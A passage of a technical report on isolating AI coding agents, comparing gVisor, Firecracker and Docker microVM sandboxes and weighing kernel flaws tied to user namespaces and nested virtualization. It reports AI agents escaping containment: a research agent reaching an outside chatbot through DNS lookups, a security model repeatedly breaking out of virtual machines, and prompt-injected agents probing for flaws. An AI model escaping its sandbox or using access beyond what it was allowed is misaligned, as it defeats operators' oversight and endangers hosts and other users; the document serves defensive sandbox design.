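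Perot and Chen built a demonstration along these lines, with three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes. One agent runs its code in another sandbox that contains its own copy of Docker. The agent controls that copy through a socket, which would give an attacker who took over the agent access to the containers in the code sandbox but not to the host's Docker. For another agent, they turn off Chrome's own sandbox and rely on gVisor alone. They say the whole set-up makes no practical sense, and they turned off authentication for simplicity, but separating the agent from its code would be useful in a real deployment.

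Running gVisor inside another sandbox brings the old problem back. Root normally sets up the sandbox, but gVisor's *Rootless* explains that an ordinary user who starts gVisor needs a user namespace from the underlying kernel, and an ordinary Docker container blocks that. The simplest rootless mode also lacks gVisor's network stack, so a sandbox that needs a connection has to use the host's. Some projects nest gVisor anyway. Dangerzone, which converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs, designed its gVisor sandbox to run inside the Docker or Podman container it already used, so that users wouldn't have to install anything else.

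### gVisor's security record

The project publishes the gVisor Security Record, a list of high-impact vulnerabilities, most of them in Linux, that shows whether gVisor protected against each one. The entries come mainly from the security bulletins of Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for running containers. The record lists 109 vulnerabilities and marks 105 of them (96%) as "defended". Only six are from before 2022. All 28 from 2025 are marked as defended, as are 24 of the 25 listed so far for 2026.

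The record lists four exceptions:

- In 2021, attackers could exploit a race in how runc prepared a container's files. gVisor's runtime prepared them in a similar way and needed a patch.
- Retbleed, from 2022, is a processor flaw that can leak kernel memory. gVisor can't fix it, because programs in a sandbox still run directly on the processor.
- A 2024 flaw let a malicious container image read files on hosts with graphics processors (GPUs). The faulty code ran outside the sandbox.
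- A 2026 flaw exposed one customer's data to another on shared NVIDIA GPUs.

According to the record, a virtual machine would have prevented the two GPU flaws but not the other two.

The mix of flaws that gVisor defends against is encouraging for nesting, because roughly forty of the 109 entries concern traffic control or packet filtering, which are among the parts of Linux that user namespaces open to ordinary users. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) shows why such flaws often don't work against it, using the example of a flaw in Linux's packet sockets that an attacker could exploit with a capability Docker grants by default. The Sentry had never implemented the socket feature that contained the flaw, so gVisor didn't have it.

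The record behind the 96% figure is good evidence that a separate implementation of Linux avoids many of Linux's flaws, but weak evidence about how hard gVisor itself is to break. The figure isn't the chance that gVisor stops an attack, because the project chose which vulnerabilities to include. Nearly all of them are flaws in other software, most often the Linux code that gVisor was built to keep out of reach, so the list provides little evidence about flaws in the Sentry. The entries give verdicts but don't describe tests of exploits against gVisor. The record also applies "defended" to a flaw in the download library curl and to unsafe loading of machine-learning models. gVisor doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting either of them inside a sandbox, so the word can only mean that the damage stays there.

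### What it costs in speed

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. Maiti estimates that gVisor slows sequential file reads by about 20 to 40% and adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection, which hardly matters when the language model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. He doesn't explain how he measured this, and he calls the arrangement that includes gVisor the "target architecture", so the figures may not come from the agents in daily use.

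He considers the slower reads acceptable because his agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. The slowdown may matter more for a coding agent, because installing packages and compiling a large project involve many small file operations, and the developer has to wait for them.

Older figures are much worse. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 study in which system calls took 2 to 11 times as long under gVisor, but that study predates systrap and directfs. gVisor also restores saved sandboxes faster than it used to, which could help an operator who wants a fresh one for every task. In tests its developers published in November 2026, restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from a slow disk took 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106. It took 71 milliseconds when the host already had the data in memory.

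### Build tools that fail

gVisor implements 274 of the 350 Linux system calls for ordinary PC processors at least partly, according to gVisor's compatibility table. Many programs can do without the other 76, because their libraries fall back on a different call. gVisor's *Applications* nevertheless warns that there "always will be" missing features and bugs, and that the only way to know whether a program works is to try it.

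At Tencent, Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 coding tasks from ten datasets both in ordinary containers and in gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found. gVisor's small final lead is probably noise. Without the comparison, Tencent might have blamed gVisor for the roughly 13% of tasks that also failed in ordinary containers.

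An average over so many tasks can hide problems with particular tools. Of 89 terminal tasks that all passed in ordinary containers, five failed in gVisor before the fixes and two still failed afterwards. More than half of the 74,379 tasks came from one dataset, and many of the failures came from a few projects, where a single fix could repair hundreds of tasks.

Some of the failures came from gVisor itself. It lacked a system call for copying data between files, and an error in another call made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. Other failures came from bugs in the build tools that rarely appear on ordinary Linux. CMake can check whether a file has changed and then copy it after another process has altered it. gVisor's slower system calls give the other process more time to interfere. Gradle has a similar race condition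 when it cleans up old output and runs tests in parallel. Tan and colleagues don't count these races as gVisor bugs, but a developer whose build fails only in gVisor still has to work around them.

### Flaws in the Sentry itself

The main objection to gVisor is that it replaces one large kernel with another. The Sentry imitates much of Linux, and a program of that size is bound to have flaws. Tencent's tests found several ordinary bugs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that documents vulnerabilities in gVisor's network stack. In spring 2026, a change to gVisor's source code switched the Sentry to cryptographic random numbers for security-sensitive uses, which suggests that the earlier numbers were too predictable.

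The Sentry is also growing. gVisor's developers added several major kernel interfaces in 2026 to run systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. Such additions let more software run in gVisor, including software that builds its own sandboxes, but they also give hostile code more of the Sentry to attack.

gVisor's developers have two good replies. The first is that they wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors behind Linux's worst flaws. gVisor's overview lists use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory it has already given up, among the mistakes that Go rules out, and many of the Linux flaws in the security record are of this kind. The developers also keep code that bypasses Go's protections in separate, marked files and test the Sentry continuously with random inputs. Go doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, however.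 A Sentry that checked for a capability in the wrong namespace, as Linux's PPP code did, would be just as wrong in Go.

Second, an attacker who takes over the Sentry still needs a flaw in Linux to reach the host. gVisor and Linux share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to defeat both. This makes the two layers far more independent than two sandboxes that share a kernel.

That protects the developer's laptop but not her token, because whoever controls the Sentry controls everything in its sandbox, including the agent, its files and its network connections. The token is safer outside the sandbox. Maiti, who found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings, moves credentials into a separate container that adds them to the agent's requests. But his agents reach that container as if it were on the same machine, which suggests that the two share a Kubernetes pod. If they also share a gVisor sandbox,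 they share a Sentry, and an attacker who took it over could read the credentials. Running the credential proxy in its own sandbox would avoid this.

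## The case for a separate guest kernel: microVMs

gVisor imitates Linux in an ordinary program, whereas a microVM runs a real Linux kernel as a guest on a very simple virtual machine. Vercel, whose Sandbox service runs code for AI agents, calls the microVM the standard way for agents to run untrusted code. If the developer moves her agent from a container into a microVM, bubblewrap can have the user namespaces it needs, and her laptop's kernel no longer has to provide them.

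### What the inner sandbox opens inside a guest

The developer administers her microVM, so she can allow user namespaces in it, or exempt bubblewrap from Ubuntu's restriction, without changing the laptop's settings. Programs in the microVM can then reach more kernel code, but only the guest's. If the guest lacks the fix for the traffic-control flaw that Cloudflare's engineers found, a hostile MCP server could crash the guest and end the agent's session, but the laptop would keep running.

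The processor runs the guest's programs and kernel directly, and control passes to the host when the guest needs something from outside, such as data from its disk. On a Linux host, the KVM hypervisor keeps a table that translates the guest's memory addresses into the host's real ones, so the guest can use only the memory it was given. The virtual machine monitor imitates the disk, the network card and other devices. A flaw in either, or in the host code they rely on, could let an attacker escape the guest.

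Exposing more of the guest's kernel adds some risk, because several of the virtual machine escapes published in 2026 start from root in the guest. A script that becomes root by exploiting a kernel flaw it can reach through user namespaces is one step closer to the laptop. But many agents already have root in their virtual machine because they need to install software, and in that case user namespaces give programs outside the inner sandbox little extra power.

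As with gVisor, the developer's token is safer outside, because whoever controls the guest's kernel can read everything in the guest.

### Firecracker and Kata Containers

According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), Firecracker runs as an ordinary program and uses KVM to create its microVMs. Much of its security comes from emulating few devices, since each device a monitor emulates adds host code that handles data from the guest. QEMU, the long-established general-purpose monitor, has nearly 2 million lines of C code, according to E2B's *Firecracker vs QEMU*. E2B sells agent sandboxes built on Firecracker, so it has an interest in the comparison, but more devices do mean more code for a guest to attack.

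A Firecracker flaw from April 2026 shows the benefit of leaving optional features off. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports that a root user in a guest could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might run code on the host. The flaw was in a way of connecting devices that operators have to turn on, so the default configuration was not affected. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it.

Firecracker also comes with the jailer, a program that confines the monitor with ordinary Linux protections. If an attacker breaks out of the guest and takes over the monitor, the jailer's restrictions still apply. This is also a nested sandbox, but the jailer sets it up from outside, as root, before the guest starts, so nobody has to loosen a layer to allow it. The jailer has had flaws too, including CVE-2026-1386, from January, which could let a user overwrite files on the host under certain circumstances.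 AWS fixed it in versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 and advises operators who can't upgrade to restrict access to the jailer's folder.

Kata Containers applies the same idea to existing container systems by running each container in a lightweight virtual machine. Operators can keep their usual container tools because Kata replaces runc.

Companies that run strangers' code side by side have a strong reason to choose microVMs. Amazon states in its bulletin on runc flaws, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), that it doesn't consider containers a security boundary or use them to separate customers. *What is Firecracker*, by Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, puts the kernel that containers share at around 30 million lines. A company with thousands of customers on shared machines can't tolerate even one bug in that code that lets an attacker take over the host.

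*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM. Ghosh chose Firecracker because he considers it the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for this. His first version doesn't yet use the jailer, Firecracker's second line of defence. It also fixes the guest's kernel at Linux 6.1, which is too old for Sandlock, so an operator who wants an inner sandbox inside the guest would need bubblewrap or a simpler Landlock tool.

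### Docker's agent sandboxes

Coding agents often build and run containers, which is awkward when the agent is already in one. The operator could give the agent access to the host's Docker, but Docker warns that this exposes her whole environment. She could instead run a second Docker inside the container, but Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that this requires elevated privileges, which "undermine the isolation you set up in the first place". Bubblewrap causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

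Docker Sandboxes, launched in April 2026, give each agent a microVM with a private Docker Engine, the program that builds and runs containers. The agent can use every Docker feature, and its containers run on the microVM's kernel. The agent cannot reach the Docker Engine on the laptop.

Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for this product because Firecracker runs only on Linux with KVM, and many developers use macOS or Windows. Docker's monitor uses each system's built-in hypervisor. This makes the product practical for laptops, but Firecracker's record isn't evidence of how secure Docker's monitor is. Outsiders also have less opportunity to check Docker's monitor because, according to Prasakis, Docker Sandboxes isn't open source.

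If the install script runs with the developer's agent in one of these sandboxes and takes over the guest's kernel, it can steal less than it could in her container. Docker keeps credentials on the laptop, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, by a team trying out the product, gives the example of signing in to Claude from inside a sandbox. The session token is stored on the host, so a compromised sandbox can't steal it, but the source code is still in the guest.

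The proxy also decides which sites the sandbox may connect to. Vercel warns that an agent doesn't have to break out of a virtual machine if the network rules leave one path open. By default, Docker allows some broad groups of addresses, such as everything under googleapis.com, and advises users to remove the entries they don't need. Ghosh goes further and gives the guest no network card. Its connections go through a channel to a proxy on the host, which checks each one and looks up domain names itself. He cites an incident OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox used domain name lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

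Some parts of the agent's setup remain outside the microVM. Docker's *Architecture* explains that local MCP servers registered through Docker's gateway run on the host, so an attacker who takes over one of their packages can run code there. Supported agents also share a store of skills (reusable instructions), which every sandbox can write to unless the user opts out. A hostile script in one sandbox could presumably leave instructions in the store for an agent in another.

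The project directory is the easiest way out. By default, Docker shares the developer's actual files with the guest, so changes appear on her laptop immediately. A hostile script could alter a build file or a Git hook, a small program that Git runs automatically at certain moments. If the developer later builds the project or makes a commit on her laptop, the altered code runs with her full access, even if the virtual machine has no flaws. Docker warns that Git hooks don't appear in Git's list of changes, so they need a separate check.

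Docker's clone mode is safer because the guest gets a read-only view of the project and works on a private copy. The developer fetches the agent's changes through Git, which doesn't transfer hooks, but she still has to review the code before running it. Ghosh's sandbox also works on a copy, which leaves out Git's records and credential files. It returns the changes as a patch, and a separate program approves or rejects each file.

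### Starting a microVM inside a container

The conflict between the layers returns when the operator tries to start a microVM from inside an existing sandbox. Suppose she keeps her agent in a container and wants to run each tool command in its own Firecracker microVM. Firecracker must open /dev/kvm, the device file that programs use to create virtual machines through the host's kernel. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, explains that on Ubuntu, unprivileged containers lack permission to open this file, though privileged ones may have it.

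Passing in this one device is much better than making the whole container privileged. But any process in the container with permission to open the device can use KVM's code in the host's kernel directly, without first escaping from a virtual machine. As with user namespaces, the operator exposes part of the kernel for a launcher, and the MCP servers and hooks running alongside the launcher may be able to use that part too.

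Lukoshko (2026), in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*, writes that an ordinary user who could open /dev/kvm could exploit Januscape, the flaw that Arnold describes, to become root, with no virtual machine in use. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and close relatives such as AlmaLinux, for which Lukoshko writes, every user can write to the device by default, while Ubuntu limits this to root and members of a special group. An operator who wants to allow microVMs should therefore check who else can open the device, both in the container and on the host.

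She can avoid the conflict by starting the microVM from outside the container. In Kata and Docker Sandboxes, software on the host creates the virtual machine before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't need /dev/kvm. If the agent needs a new microVM for one command, it can request one from a service on the host. That service gives attackers another target, but it can reject all but a few simple requests.

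### Starting a microVM inside a cloud machine

A rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine. To start a microVM in it, the customer needs nested virtualization, a feature of the provider's hypervisor that lets a guest run its own guests. The microVM is now the inner sandbox and the cloud machine is the outer one, which again has to expose more code for the inner one to work. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, nested virtualization makes KVM use older memory-management code that modern hosts otherwise avoid, and the Januscape flaw is in that code.

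Four KVM flaws from 2026 involve nested virtualization:

- **CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape)** affects hosts with Intel and AMD processors and could let root in a guest take over the host. The faulty code dated from 2010. AlmaLinux has released fixed kernels for all its supported versions.
- **CVE-2026-64561 (Zapscape)** has nested virtualization as its main route of attack. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)*, from a maker of hosting software, warns that current kernels turn the feature on by default for both Intel and AMD.
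- **CVE-2026-89775** affects ARM64 hosts and, according to its finder, allows an escape from the guest. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reports that nested virtualization is experimental and off by default there. Linux 6.18.51 and 7.2.5 contain the fix.
- **CVE-2026-99312** affects AMD hosts. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read about 127 GB of a host's memory from their own virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Fixed kernels came out in November.

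In the first and last of these, the attacker needs root in the cloud machine. A script in a microVM there would presumably have to escape the microVM first, but a hook or MCP server running as root beside the microVM would already have that access. Other customers are also at risk, because a shared host's memory can include their virtual machines. Providers can avoid this risk by leaving the feature off, and many of those surveyed by the researchers behind CVE-2026-99312 had not enabled it on their AMD hosts.

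An operator who needs microVMs in the cloud can rent a physical machine, as Vercel does from Amazon, and start them directly on it. She can also have a service such as E2B create them. If neither suits her, she can instead use gVisor, which by default doesn't need nested virtualization.

### What a microVM costs

Firecracker's published figures are a start-up time of 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 MB. Docker says these figures don't apply to Docker Sandboxes, which use a different monitor, and in its launch article it says only that they start fast. QEMU has a stripped-down microVM mode, which E2B says is about three times slower than Firecracker. Bubblewrap takes about 30 milliseconds, so starting a new microVM for every command is feasible but noticeably slower. Using a single microVM for the agent's whole session makes the developer wait very little.

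The 5 MB covers only the virtual machine's overhead, and the guest's kernel and programs need memory too. Marc's Blog (2025), by the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker, explains that Linux tries to fill empty pages of memory because leaving them empty would waste them. That works well on a dedicated machine, but on a host with hundreds of guests, each guest should return the memory it isn't using. Firecracker can reduce memory use by cloning a running microVM. The clones share the original's memory, and each gets a private copy of any page it changes, but they need extra work so that they don't all produce the same random numbers.

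Disk use also adds up, because each Docker sandbox stores its own virtual machine image, container images and installed packages. Docker's technical documentation describes the whole arrangement as higher resource use in exchange for isolation, which is more accurate than the launch article's claim that "there is no tradeoff".

MicroVMs need hardware support for virtualization, which a managed laptop or cloud machine may not offer. File sharing can be slow because reads of project files cross the boundary between guest and host. Docker caches files to speed this up, and it advises against using a network drive as the project directory. Users in Prasakis's informal survey found file sharing cumbersome. However, the guest runs ordinary Linux, so developers should see few of the build failures that Tencent found with gVisor.

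### Evidence that the boundary can fail

*Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that a researcher had used a flaw in Linux's networking code, CVE-2026-99999, to read host memory from inside Vercel's live service, though he ran code on a host only in his lab. Vercel said that nobody in its security challenge had shown access to a customer's files, secrets or application data. The flaw was in the host's kernel, not in Firecracker. The host's kernel handles a guest's network traffic after the monitor has passed it on, so keeping the monitor small did not stop a guest from reaching the flaw.

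In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped from a conventional QEMU/KVM virtual machine. The test is weaker evidence about microVMs than about virtual machines in general, and the host ran an old Debian release with some processor protections turned off. But the model escaped again after he updated the host's kernel, and once more after he rebuilt QEMU from the newest source with only the features he needed. He concludes that "you can no longer assume a mere VM will contain" a sufficiently advanced agent.

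This result means the attacker might be the agent itself. An install script contains only the exploits its author put in it, but an agent hijacked through prompt injection can look for flaws for hours if nobody stops it, and try again when an attempt fails. Most coding agents are less skilled at this than a model built for security work, but operators can't count on that difference lasting.

### The defenders' reply

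Defenders answer that a virtual machine can still be a strong boundary if the operator gives the guest little to attack, installs fixes quickly and doesn't share the host. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) draws the first two conditions from Dinaburg's work and adds that Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained.

Giving the guest fewer devices removes whole groups of flaws, as the optional Firecracker feature showed in April. It doesn't help with flaws in KVM, which every guest on a Linux host depends on. Turning off nested virtualization, though, would have blocked guests' main route to all four KVM flaws above. A guest without a network card, such as Ghosh's, probably couldn't have reached October's networking flaw, because it never sends network packets of its own to the host.

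Fast patching helped with the November flaw. DigitalOcean fixed its hosts while they were running, without customers having to do anything. Operators who run their own hosts have a harder time. Five days after the disclosure of Januscape, Ubuntu still listed its fixes as pending for every release and advised administrators to disable nested virtualization in the meantime. Operators also can't always rely on severity ratings to decide what to patch first. The Linux kernel's CVE team rated the November flaw 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's preliminary score was 5.6. Dinaburg's model also used a flaw that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but the fix hadn't reached his distribution because nobody had recognized it as a security matter. Some of the other flaws it used were new and had no patch.

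The third measure, the choice of host, still matters when the other two fail. If a cloud customer has a physical machine to herself, a guest that reads the host's memory won't find other customers' data. The developer doesn't share her laptop with strangers, but it holds her private files, her passwords and her access to her employer's systems. If an agent might be able to break out of a virtual machine, she would do better to run the microVM on a separate machine that holds nothing else of value and can't reach the rest of her network.

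## How much danger user namespaces add: the vulnerability record

Debian leaves user namespaces open and Ubuntu restricts them largely because their developers judge the danger differently. Debian's developers made their decision in 2020 without counting the flaws that their old default had blocked, although Beaupré had asked for examples. Better evidence exists now. Google and the security company Edera have looked at which exploits and flaws depend on user namespaces, a tester has tried one 2026 flaw on dozens of Linux systems, and OpenAI has used AI agents to search part of the kernel for new flaws.

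None of these counts directly measures how many more flaws a hostile program could use once the developer loosens her container to run bubblewrap in it.

### Flaws that user namespaces contain, expose or leave alone

Some flaws are in the user namespace code itself, which was a common complaint in the early years. Dixon's *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* quotes NCC Group's 2016 guide to containers, which blamed "somewhat conflicting security models and large amount of new code" for several serious vulnerabilities. The PPP flaw of 2026 is closely related, although the mistake was in networking code.

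Many more flaws are in older kernel code that an ordinary process can run only after it becomes root in a user namespace. One example is the traffic-control bug that Cloudflare's engineers found.

Other flaws are in code that any process can use, such as the code for opening files or allocating memory. They are as dangerous in a default container as in a loosened one, so letting bubblewrap run doesn't add to the risk from them.

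User namespaces also make some flaws less harmful. Edera has little reason to praise them, because it sells a product that gives each container its own kernel, but it acknowledges in *Kubernetes Finally Has User Namespace Support. The Shared Kernel Problem Remains* that they would have limited the damage from several serious container escapes. It also advises companies with many customers on shared machines to turn the feature on. But this benefit comes from the namespace that the runtime creates around the whole container, so it doesn't offset the risk of loosening the container's restrictions for bubblewrap.

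### Google's share and Edera's count

The oldest of the figures is Google's, which Loutfi cited in 2023: 44% of the exploits that Google saw required unprivileged user namespaces.

This figure is a share of exploits, and exploit writers choose which flaws to work on. Most distributions left user namespaces open at the time, so writers had little reason to avoid flaws that required them. If more systems closed them, some writers would presumably turn to other flaws, and the share would fall without the kernel becoming any safer. The figure is good evidence that attackers found user namespaces useful in 2023, but a poor estimate of today's share.

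Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* lists just over 40 kernel CVEs from 2020 to 2025. In one place, Edera describes them as "only reachable when user namespaces are enabled". But when explaining how it compiled the list, Edera gives a weaker description that also includes flaws that user namespaces made substantially easier to exploit.

Edera's breakdown by part of the kernel adds up to 42:

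- 18 in nf_tables, the kernel's packet-filtering code
- 6 in eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel
- 5 in filesystems and mounting
- 4 in other networking code
- 3 in io_uring
- 6 elsewhere

The eBPF entries show why the wording matters. When Edera tested a container on Amazon's cloud, the kernel blocked an eBPF program from loading, with or without a user namespace. On that system, at least, creating a user namespace would not have been enough to exploit a flaw that requires loading an eBPF program.

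The nf_tables entries are the strongest evidence in Edera's list, because an ordinary process needs a user namespace to configure packet filters. gVisor's security record also contains many such flaws. Edera reports that attackers used CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in the code that sets up filesystems, to escape from real Kubernetes containers, and that an exploit for CVE-2024-1086, an nf_tables flaw, worked 99.4% of the time.

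The yearly numbers are harder to interpret. Edera counts one nf_tables flaw for 2021, five for 2022, eight for 2023 and four for 2024. It says researchers discovered this route into the kernel around 2021 or 2022, so the count probably rose because more people were looking for flaws. The fall in 2024 could mean that the code was improving or that researchers had moved on.

### What Edera's probe measured

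Edera also measured kernel attack surface directly, with a program that tries 40 kernel operations and records which ones get through. Its *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* counts an operation as out of reach if the kernel refuses it for lack of permission. Any other result counts as reached, even an error about invalid input, because the kernel has by then run some of the code behind the operation. This rule is sensible because an attacker can exploit a bug in code that later returns an error.

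In the first test, an unprivileged container could reach 8 of the 40 operations without a user namespace and 27 with one. Edera calls this a 262% increase, which is the 21 newly reachable operations divided by the original 8. But the total rose by only 19, or 238%, so two of the original operations must have become unreachable. Edera's published results show one of them, creating a user namespace, which worked from the container but failed from inside the new namespace.

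Its later test is closer to the developer's situation. On one machine running Ubuntu 24.04, a default Docker container reached 9 of the 40 operations, and a container under Sysbox reached 33. Sysbox is a runtime that gives every container a user namespace so that Docker can run inside it. It still blocked seven operations that a privileged container could perform, including loading eBPF programs. A container loosened just enough to run bubblewrap would probably reach between 9 and 33.

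In the same test, a Kubernetes pod without any security settings reached 13 operations. Turning on the runtime's default seccomp filter, which takes little effort, reduced that to 9.

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of operations. Edera picked ones that normally require privileges, such as mounting filesystems and creating network devices, which are the operations that user namespaces make available to unprivileged programs. If it had picked 40 operations that any program may perform, such as reading a file, the increase would have been zero. The probe also gives every operation the same weight, whether the code behind it is a few lines or a whole packet filter.

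Scores are also not comparable between systems with different kernels. Edera itself points out that its product scores 40 out of 40, the worst possible result, because the program in each sandbox is root on a kernel that serves only that sandbox. The same reasoning applies to bubblewrap in the developer's microVM.

Edera also had a container try to create 20 types of virtual network device from inside a user namespace. The container created nine and reached the driver's code for the other eleven. In the process, the kernel loaded more than 15 modules that had not been in use. Allowing user namespaces can therefore leave more kernel code running on the host, and other containers may be able to reach some of it.

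### One flaw on many distributions

A flaw from July 2026 makes it possible to compare the policies themselves. OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531) is in the kernel's code for Open vSwitch, a software network switch, and an ordinary user needs a user namespace to reach it. It depends on a change that removed a size limit from that code, so kernels that never received the change are unaffected. On 28 July, the security site Openwall, which hosts the oss-sec mailing list, carried a table of results for dozens of systems. These are the ones that bear on user namespaces:

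| System | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 and 13 | Exploitable by default | Any user may create user namespaces |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | Blocked by default | AppArmor restriction |
| Ubuntu 26.04 with the restriction off | Exploitable | Nothing else blocked the flaw |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Exploitable by default | The restriction did not hold |
| Arch Linux, regular kernel | Exploitable by default | User namespaces are open |
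| Arch Linux, hardened kernel | Blocked by default | Only root may create user namespaces |
| Arch Linux, hardened kernel with user namespaces open | Exploitable | Nothing else blocked the flaw |
| Oracle Linux 8, 9 and 10 | Not exploitable as installed | The Open vSwitch modules are missing |
| Debian 11 | Unaffected | The kernel kept the size limit |

Ubuntu 26.04 and the hardened Arch kernel each became exploitable once the tester turned off their restrictions on user namespaces, so those restrictions had stopped the attack. This is better evidence of the policy's effect than comparing Ubuntu 26.04 with Debian 13, because those two systems differ in many other ways.

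Ubuntu 24.04's restriction stopped a direct attempt to exploit the flaw, but the tester bypassed it and the exploit worked, so such a limit isn't fully reliable. The table covers default settings, so it doesn't show whether the extra hardening Canonical recommended in 2025 would have helped. Ubuntu 26.04's good result also depends on its default settings, which LXD can change.

Debian 11 also leaves user namespaces open, but it was unaffected because its older kernel didn't contain the flaw. Oracle's result shows that leaving out unneeded kernel modules can be as effective as restricting who may use them.

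The table covers only hosts. In a default Docker container, the seccomp filter should have stopped a hostile install script from reaching this flaw, even on Debian 13. If the developer had loosened that container's restrictions so that bubblewrap could run, her hooks and MCP servers could have reached the faulty code.

We can't tell from OVSwrap alone how often restricting user namespaces prevents an attack. Two other flaws that year, DirtyClone and pedit COW (named after the packet-editing part of traffic control), also needed a user namespace.

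### Copy Fail, which needed no namespace

The best-known Linux flaw of the spring would have got past all of these restrictions. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was in code from 2017 in the kernel's cryptographic interface, which ordinary programs could use without any capability. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that the flaw let ordinary users become root by altering the kernel's in-memory copies of files they were only allowed to read. Containers on a host can share those copies, so the flaw also threatened the boundary between containers.

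The kernel's developers received the report on 23 March and committed a fix on 1 April. Public disclosure followed on 29 April, and by the next day the university was passing on reports of real attacks. Many distributions hadn't shipped the fix yet. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) lists containerized AI agents with shell access among the systems at risk.

The researchers who found the flaw confirmed that Ubuntu 24.04, among other systems, was vulnerable, and its restriction on user namespaces didn't help. Docker's default filter didn't help either until Docker added a rule for the cryptographic interface. An operator who kept her container's settings strict was as exposed as one who loosened them. A strict seccomp filter on the inner sandbox could have helped more here than the outer sandbox did.

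More flaws followed quickly. Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* counts four major privilege escalation flaws in about 14 days, all variations on one pattern, including one named DirtyDecrypt (CVE-2026-31635). But they were in different parts of the kernel, and whether an attacker needs a user namespace depends on the part. An operator therefore can't tell from their resemblance to Copy Fail whether closing user namespaces protects her from Fragnesia or Dirty Frag, and has to check the advisory for each flaw.

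Red Hat's article also describes a test of how much a reachable flaw helps an attacker. Its author tried to break out of a container on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. He became root inside the container almost immediately but "still couldn't escape to the host". This shows that a working flaw doesn't always defeat every layer at once, though a single attempt doesn't prove that escape was impossible. In the developer's case, an attacker who got that far could have stolen the token but not taken over the laptop.

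### A triage of 481 CVEs

Hundreds of new kernel CVEs can appear in a month, and most are nothing like Copy Fail. The kernel's developers began assigning CVE numbers under their own broad rule in February 2024. Edera's list covers years before and after that change, so totals from the two periods aren't comparable.

In July 2026 Sultan Alsawaf, an engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used AI models to try to find out how many of these CVEs deserve attention. Alsawaf (2026), posted on oss-sec on July 23, covers all 481 kernel CVEs published since the beginning of the month. Cheaper models discarded the obviously harmless ones. More capable models then read the code behind the rest and tried to refute each finding that still looked serious. The triage cost about $192.

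The triage found no flaw that called for an emergency patch on Linux systems in general. It described nine flaws in detail, each of which mattered only to some systems, such as those with a particular network card, AMD's encrypted virtual machines or a file server built into the kernel. Only one of the nine, CVE-2026-63911, explicitly depended on user namespaces. That flaw is in a recent addition to the kernel's IPsec code, which encrypts network traffic, so it affects only kernels that include the addition. The triage also considered whether an attacker could combine several lesser flaws to become root. The one combination that looked plausible would also have needed user namespaces, but Alsawaf calls it a hypothesis.

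One in nine is much lower than Google's 44%, but the two figures measure different things. Alsawaf's nine include flaws that attackers use over a network or from inside a virtual machine, where user namespaces hardly matter. Google's figure covers exploits that people had written.

The triage is good evidence that the raw number of CVEs exaggerates the danger. It is weaker evidence about any single flaw, because its models often dismissed flaws on the basis that the kernel's developers had already fixed them. The models dismissed Januscape, the virtual machine flaw, for this reason, although Ubuntu's fixes were slow to arrive. They also dismissed CVE-2026-53362, partly for the same reason. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's agents used that flaw in a security incident, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

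CISA's list includes only flaws that somebody has exploited, so it is another check on the totals. By late August it had more than two dozen Linux kernel flaws, accumulated over several years, compared with 481 new kernel CVEs in about three weeks of July. But the list omits flaws that have been exploited without anyone noticing.

Alsawaf was also looking for emergencies that affect everyone, and a coding agent's machine is not typical. His report mentions two memory errors that an attacker could reach in a default configuration, one in the kernel's network bridge and one in its channel between virtual machines and their hosts. He ranks them lower because the models found no way to use either to gain full control. That ranking is reasonable for a server where only trusted people can run programs, but someone who runs strangers' install scripts every day has more reason to apply those fixes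 early.

### OpenAI's audit of the kernel

Alsawaf's models examined flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but that autumn OpenAI searched for unfixed ones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the company's agents found and wrote patches for 948 flaws that allow local privilege escalation in Linux. The run cost $1.2 million in computing.

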